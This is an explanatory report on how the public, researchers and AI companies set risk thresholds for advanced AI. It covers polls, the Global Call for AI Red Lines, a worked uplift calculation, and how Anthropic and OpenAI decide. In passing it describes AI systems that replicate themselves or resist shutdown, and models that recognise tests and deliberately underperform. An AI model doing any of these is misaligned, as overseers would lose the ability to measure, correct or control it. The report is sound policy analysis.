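Few polls ask people to accept or refuse a particular probability of catastrophe, but an Australian survey of 933 people did. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. About half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

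These questions are informative because they include what people would have to give up for safety. The delay reduces the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so if people who support it are weighing expected harms, they must think a catastrophe is at least 22 times as bad as a ten-year delay. By the same reasoning, those who refuse the 1% gamble must think a catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as going without the benefits. But the other half did not rule out the gamble, so the public has no single risk tolerance that a company could adopt. Respondents may also have imagined anything from a large cyberattack to human extinction when they read "catastrophic".

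Noetel, who ran the survey and argues for stronger regulation, reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that expert forecasts make AI at least 4,000 times riskier. This comparison is hard to interpret. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times the risk would mean 600,000 deaths a year. That appears to be an average over possible futures, most with no catastrophe and a few with an enormous one. Some respondents who asked for aviation's standards may have been thinking of a product that rarely fails, rather than a limit on the chance of a catastrophe this century. Such a limit would also have to be turned into a threshold for a model, which may not be possible.

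Expert estimates also vary with the definition of catastrophe. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. MIT's definition includes $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, either of which is far more likely than a million deaths. Anyone who sets a 1% limit therefore has to specify which of these outcomes it applies to.

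American pollsters have mostly asked about general worries. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Both polls suggest that the public wants more caution, but they don't show how much.

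People who worry about AI do not always treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some respondents may not have thought much about their answer, or may see no way for their vote to affect the risk.

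### What the public would prohibit

Most Americans seem to want conditions on AI development more than a permanent ban. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for the off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, a difference that sampling error could produce.

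The 82% supported putting the burden of proof on developers, but that doesn't settle what a company would have to show. If no company could show it, the condition would work as a ban, even though voters may have understood it as temporary. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so some of the 82% might object if their condition halted development indefinitely.

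Most Americans also support letting the federal government block a particular AI system if it is risky. Support was 80% in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults. The experts' neutral score on a strict deployment rule is compatible with this result, because an official with the power to block a system can weigh all the evidence, whereas a strict rule would block it automatically based on a risk estimate that many experts distrust.

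### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, or outright prohibitions, with robust enforcement. More than 200 people had signed when it launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The campaign now lists over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, have signed, so the call has some support within AI companies.

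The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They give examples but do not endorse a particular list, leaving that to scientists and diplomats. Some examples would limit what AI systems can do, prohibiting those that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. Others would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance.

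An evaluation can provide evidence about what a model can do but not much about how people use it. A company could test whether its model can copy itself to another computer, but no test of the model would reveal that a government had connected it to missiles. A prohibition on uses therefore needs inspectors or informants as well as evaluators. The organisers suggest a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

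Their strict definition also doesn't quite fit one of their examples. They cite OpenAI's policy for models with a critical level of hacking ability as an existing red line, but that policy halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. By the definition Schuett and colleagues used, it is a capability threshold. Diplomats who agreed to "red lines" without settling whether safeguards allow development to continue could later disagree about whether a safeguarded model had crossed one.

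The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that rival states can agree on. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. The campaign reports six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but not the broader agreement on AI red lines that it called for.

### What the public wants disclosed

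The public most clearly wants to see test results. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported requiring companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful systems", and the same share wanted independent review of those systems before deployment. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

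There is also support for disclosure to officials. Researchers at CISSM, a University of Maryland centre for security studies, found that 78% of respondents favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. The figure was 77% in 2024, so this support predates the incidents of 2026. The researchers also found that 74% favoured making companies disclose information to the government, including about training data, to support audits and pre-release tests.

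These majorities are large partly because the policies seem to have no drawbacks. The Verasight wording mentions no drawback to publication, although some results could help attackers or competitors. People would probably be more divided if asked to choose between full publication and a confidential report to a safety institute.

Distrust of companies is one likely reason for the demand. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. In Australia, Noetel found that 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. Nine in ten said that mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would increase their trust.

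### Different criteria or stricter ones?

On catastrophic harm, the public and experts seem to want mostly the same things. Both want independent checks and doubt that companies can judge themselves. In Quinnipiac's polling, people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and misuse is also a major part of company thresholds. The disagreement is probably over how strict to be. Someone who would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even for enormous benefits will find many more results alarming than a company that considers the same risk manageable.

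Other public concerns have no counterpart in most company thresholds. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. Most also wanted the government to minimise environmental harm. A model that could replace truck drivers might not cross any threshold for weapons, hacking or loss of control, however strict. Addressing job losses would require a different threshold or a different kind of policy, since they depend on how employers use a model as well as on what it can do.

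The experts and the public also considered different disclosure rules. The experts rated whether a company should publish that a model has exceeded a threshold. Verasight's respondents supported publishing test results whether or not anything had gone wrong. If a model scored just below every threshold, the first rule would not require an announcement, while the second would let outsiders see how close the model had come and apply their own criteria to the scores.

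The polls can't show how people would apply those criteria to an actual result. Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that most said they had a basic or working understanding of AI, while few considered themselves experts. A pollster could show such people the results of the same novice trial, including its small sample and comparison group, and ask whether the company should release the model, add safeguards or tell the government. Their answers would be easier to compare with a company's decision than answers about whether AI is moving too fast.

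## Can a threshold be derived from a tolerable level of risk?

Someone who refuses a 1% risk of catastrophe has set a limit on harm, but a company needs a limit it can compare with test results. Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out how capable a model would have to be for its risk to exceed that level, and make that capability the threshold. Later decisions would rely mainly on capability tests, whose results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

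### From tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Whoever sets the limit has to specify which scenarios count, over what period, and whether to include indirect effects such as job losses. These choices affect how high the limit is. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. For AI, a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

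The next step is a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. For example, the AI's knowledge of biology might help a terrorist group design, make and release a weapon that kills a number of people. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. Companies that set capability thresholds without estimating risk may accept far more risk from hacking than from biology without realising it, and a common unit such as expected deaths would reveal the difference. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after a test that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

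The main drawback of risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands very well why AI systems fail. The information needed for an estimate is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about potential attackers. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds as one input to decisions, and would rely on them more if the estimates improved.

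### A worked example

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. That makes 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. A regulator is willing to tolerate an increase of another 0.01. The model can then double each attempt's chance of success without exceeding the limit, so the company sets its threshold at an uplift of 2 times. More generally, if the model changes only the chance of success:

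largest tolerable uplift = 1 + tolerated increase ÷ (attempts × chance of success)

| Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | Successful attacks a year without the model | Largest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2 times |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 11 times |

Suppose a trial finds that people with the model succeed 1.5 times as often as people without it. At the original success rate, this result is below the threshold if there are 10 attempts a year and well above it if there are 100. The right threshold for the test therefore depends on the number of attempts, which the test doesn't measure.

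The model can also change the number of attempts. If its release encourages five more attempts a year, making 15, the tolerable uplift falls from 2 times to about 1.3. Safeguards raise the tolerable uplift. If they deny the model's help to nine of the original 10 attempts, the remaining one could receive an uplift of 11 times before the total passed the limit.

### How other industries choose a limit

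Few regulators have worked out a tolerable risk from first principles. Koessler and colleagues found that some looked at risks people already accept in everyday life, such as driving, and that most seem to have copied other industries or countries. Copying may explain why many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity.

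Limits on accidents that kill many people vary far more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a UK limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion per year, 100,000 times stricter, for fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch nuclear regulator is especially averse to large accidents. Its formula allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but requires one with 100 deaths to be a hundred times as rare, at once in 10 million years.

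Many industries require any risk in the middle of the three bands described earlier to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The principle comes from a 1974 British law on workplace safety. In UK nuclear regulation, the middle band for a member of the public lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Critics find ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation. Applied to AI, it could require a company to add a cheap safeguard to a model that had not reached any capability threshold.

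Engineers can estimate whether a design meets limits like these by testing its components, recording failures in service and combining the rates. They don't need to fly an aircraft for a billion hours. AI companies have no comparable record. Misuse is also harder to predict than mechanical failure, because it depends on what attackers decide to do. Estimates vary widely even for laboratory accidents, which don't involve an attacker. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accidental release could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers disputed its assumptions.

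### Attempts to estimate AI risk

Without a record of failures, researchers mostly ask experts to estimate the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends combining their judgement with test results as they come in. It also warns that experts may overestimate a risk after a recent, high-profile failure.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) turns a hypothetical test result into an estimate of deaths. In the scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning an attack. Righetti estimates how many people could then carry out an attack, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Without further safeguards, the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic caused by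 a lone attacker or very small group rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

The uncertainty is large. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to only 0.6%. If a regulator tolerated an increase of 0.7 percentage points, the scenario would exceed the limit on Righetti's central estimate but not on the reviewers'. If the limit were 0.1 points, the scenario would exceed it on both estimates. So even rough estimates can be enough to make a decision when the limit is far enough from them.

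Righetti's calculation also depends heavily on judgements about how likely people are to attempt an attack, which capability tests cannot check. The number of people able to make the virus and carry out an attack rises elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are assumed to be less likely to try than trained biologists.

Surveys of forecasters are hard to reconcile with each other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally,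 the experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about a slightly broader kind of outbreak for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5% did, slightly fewer than in the group without AI. Participants then imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied the success rate by five, and their median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled. In the worked example, risk rises in proportion to uplift. A threshold based on that assumption could be too strict if laboratory skill is only one of several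 obstacles, as these forecasts suggest.

How capable a model can safely be also depends partly on safeguards that only governments can require. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

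Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, but estimates of their risk are still rough. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models that multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated how each factor changes with an AI system's scores on hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor accounted for the increase across the models, so a test that covered only the chance of success would miss much of it.

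Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, in which ransomware attacks target small and medium-sized businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models prompted to act as experts. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

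Broader surveys are even less useful for setting a threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Even with pragmatic safeguards, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of doing so. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. If they are even roughly right, the risk from AI is far above the limits that regulators set for nuclear power. But the figures are for AI as a whole, so a company can't use them to decide which model to hold back.

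### The Berkeley thresholds

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity chose not to wait for better estimates. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that developers can compare directly with test results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would pose an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did any of the following:

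- raised an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points
- improved the accuracy or completeness of an attacker's plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- took a novice at least halfway to an expert's performance, if that was a gain of at least 10 points.

They justify these numbers as a margin of safety. A "severe" increase would bring a novice up to expert level, so they set the threshold at a lower, "substantial" increase, close to a 25-point warning line that Anthropic had used. They want the margin because testers may underestimate a model, users can get around its safeguards, and a company can't recall a model after publishing its weights. These reasons explain why the threshold should be below expert level, but not why it should be 25 points rather than 15 or 35.

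The margin may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose the attack in the worked example has five stages and an attacker has a 25% chance of passing each one, so the overall chance of success is about 0.1%. A model that adds 25 points at one stage doubles that chance, and with 10 attempts a year, the increase uses up the whole tolerance. A model that adds 24 points at every stage stays under the 25-point limit but multiplies the overall chance by about 29. Raman and colleagues recommend testing how capabilities interact, and their comparison with experts might catch such a model.

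They are less confident about their threshold for deception. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it could tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing would give 50%, and a model that does noticeably better might be able to underperform deliberately when it recognises a test. But as they acknowledge, a model could hide its ability to recognise tests by answering at random, so a score of 50% doesn't show that it is safe.

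### Absolute or marginal risk?

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk. They would state it as a number of deaths or attacks rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

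It is hard to choose the baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. If a company counts its competitors' current models as part of the existing risk, its own model may seem to add almost nothing. If it also counts models that it expects competitors to release, each company can justify a reckless release by predicting that others will do the same. Raman and colleagues call comparison with existing models a "slippery slope", especially for models with published weights. In the worked example, ten releases that each added 0.01 successful attacks a year would together add ten times what the regulator meant to tolerate.

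A company deciding whether to withhold one model still has reason to look at marginal risk. But a regulator can restrict every company's models and is responsible for the total risk. It therefore makes sense for a regulator to limit the absolute risk from AI and for companies to report how much risk each release adds, measured from a fixed baseline.

### Who should choose the tolerable level?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally choose the tolerable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when outsiders would suffer the harm. Saeri and colleagues' experts saw the same mismatch, judging AI users and the public most vulnerable but giving developers and governing bodies most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that makers of food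 and medicines are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe. They object to Google alone deciding where its threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and how to respond.

Regulators would still face hard choices about values. Koessler and colleagues ask how to weigh lives against scientific advances, and how much to count future generations. Maritime regulators simplified a similar problem by borrowing aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. A national regulator would also be choosing for people in other countries. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic elsewhere.

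The EU's Code of Practice leaves companies to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they lack the security intelligence to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. A government could decide how much risk is tolerable, estimate the number of attempts, and tell each company the most uplift its model may give an attacker. The company would measure the uplift, and the government could keep most of its intelligence secret.

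## How do AI companies set their thresholds?

So far, AI companies both decide how much help a model may give an attacker and measure how much it gives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe the process in enough detail to follow it from the first worry about a threat to an executive's decision. Every step requires judgement, and the two companies often judge differently.

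### Choosing the threats

A company begins with a threat model, an account of who could use an AI model to cause harm and how. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it can measure the capability and the harm is plausible, severe, out of reach with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement qualify. Because the capability must be measurable, a danger can go without a threshold if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information.

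Companies also have to decide how severe a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the second threshold but not the first. OpenAI says the definitions may differ because the Preparedness Framework reflects its own practices, while the other document meets legal requirements. Anthropic gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

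Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage with catastrophic results, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns hacking, the first area in which OpenAI placed a model at its highest level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A model with the same hacking skill would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds on that basis alone.

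Companies can also drop a threat from their frameworks, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, replies that society could not cope with persuasion at the old Critical level even if it tried to prepare. In 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", but without any tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

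### Writing the threshold

After choosing a threat, a company describes the level of ability that would make the threat serious. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
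| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| What they can do with it | Make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Published pass mark | None | None |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
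| Who finds out | The board, an oversight trust and staff, then the public through redacted reports | A board committee, then the public when OpenAI releases a major model |

The two similar-sounding descriptions would require testers to measure different things. Only OpenAI specifies a baseline. Anthropic's threshold covers deploying the weapon as well as making it, and applies only to weapons capable of catastrophe. Neither company defines how much help is "significant" or "meaningful".

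Anthropic's policy also does not commit the company to notifying a government when a model crosses this threshold, although separate documents cover its legal duties. Google aims to tell governments in some circumstances.

### Turning the words into tests

Companies can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxies. OpenAI's tests cover five stages in developing and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Some questions ask how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. For its automated tests, the company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance as alert thresholds, but its framework doesn't include the scores. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

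In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are reasonable concerns, but a company that chooses its tests after seeing the model has more room to choose convenient ones. The current policy still doesn't specify which evaluations will determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic accepts that this creates a difficulty, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

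Testers then have to decide how hard to try to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software. It adjusts the effort to the access it expects attackers to have. If it planned to publish a model's weights, for example, it might give the model extra training on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. It might do the same for a model whose weights could be stolen, depending on how much it trusts its own security.

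Anthropic's first policy required testers to devote 1% of compute to elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. In 2024, the company replaced both figures with general requirements, including one to match the effort expected of real attackers, because it had found that specific methods go out of date and thought the science too immature to support a precise buffer. In the same revision, it allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

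### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose a company gets the invented results from earlier. Its model scores 68% on laboratory troubleshooting questions. In a trial, 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 27% using last year's public model and 10% using a search engine. The release version refuses 98% of dangerous questions.

OpenAI defines its threshold relative to the tools available in 2021. If the search engine is a fair substitute for those tools, the model has tripled the success rate and probably reached the threshold. Anthropic's staff would need to know more, because the trial did not measure whether novices could deploy a weapon or how much damage it could do. The gain of 20 percentage points is also below the 25-point limit that the Berkeley researchers proposed.

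The other companies would judge the model by different criteria. Google considers what a model could do without safeguards, so the refusals would not count at this stage. Meta asks whether its model would uniquely enable a step towards catastrophe, and a three-point gain over a public model does not seem unique. The model would meet the release criterion that xAI published in 2025, because it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

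Two companies could both say that they look closely at any model with expert-level knowledge, yet disagree about whether a score of 68% is alarming. Suppose the average specialist scores 60% on the same questions and the best scores 75%. A company that wants an early warning might set its alert threshold at 60%, while one that wants fewer false alarms might set it at 75%.

The higher biological thresholds differ more. A model crosses Anthropic's if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop new weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. A model crosses OpenAI's if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a known, regulated one with laboratory equipment and no human help. A model that could make known threats in a laboratory but could not help develop new ones would therefore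 cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

The companies also differ in how they would respond when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, and share the most worrying threats and its policy recommendations with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard at that point, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

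Numerical thresholds don't guarantee agreement either. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One sign that OpenAI's has been crossed is that a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts several months. For Anthropic, one sign is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely. If progress tripled in speed, Anthropic could conclude that its models had crossed the threshold, while OpenAI, on this measure, could not. Anthropic has revised its threshold twice since February 2026. In July it ruled out cases where AI merely stops progress from slowing down, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

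### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A board committee oversees the leadership's final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group should make its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it has to consider the downsides of a delay as well as the danger.

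The group depends on the people who run the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

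Anthropic has to get an outside review of the report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. A close decision about biological weapons would not require a review, although the Trust can ask for one at any time. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements with it. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

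These arrangements leave the main decision with executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. This is close to the option the experts in the 2024 survey liked least, letting companies set thresholds alone.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the same principle. Anthropic could deploy or store a model if it was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were ready.

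Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cited a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

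The argument that a pause could make the world less safe depends on how competitors would react. A pause removes the risk from one company's new model, so it makes the world less safe only if giving careless rivals the lead adds more risk than that. Anthropic has predicted that this could happen, but nobody has tested the prediction, and it is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing models.

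Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, but both depend on its competitors and apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when people outside the company might most want somebody to stop.

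Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause in other circumstances too, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that would require it to pause.

In return, the policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In its Risk Reports, the company must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given other companies' models. Outsiders could compare these reports to see whether the company was accepting more risk over time, which they could not learn from an announcement that a model had passed.

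### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. Before relaxing them, the company must rigorously confirm what happened and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

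The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the competitor's safeguards get worse, because attackers who can already get help elsewhere gain little from a second source. The promise to stay more protective stops two companies from repeatedly lowering their standards below each other's, but the least careful company with a comparable model can still determine how far OpenAI's standards fall.

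*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that industry standards could weaken over time when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. But OpenAI's clause applies only after another developer has acted, so OpenAI can't use it to justify weaker safeguards for the first model with a new ability.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium levels, which the company had not used in its day-to-day work. It also asked for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, in addition to misuse by people. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, particularly because it includes the risks of using a misaligned model inside the company, but still "underspecified and totally inadequate". One complaint was that the framework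 doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

At the time, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still planning that update when it announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

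The delay mattered because the framework did not yet specify which safeguards would allow work to resume after a halt at the Critical level. OpenAI was therefore defining stricter security requirements that summer while much of its research on Astra was on hold. A company that leaves this work until a model is nearly at the threshold has to decide what counts as safe enough when it has the most to lose from each week of delay.

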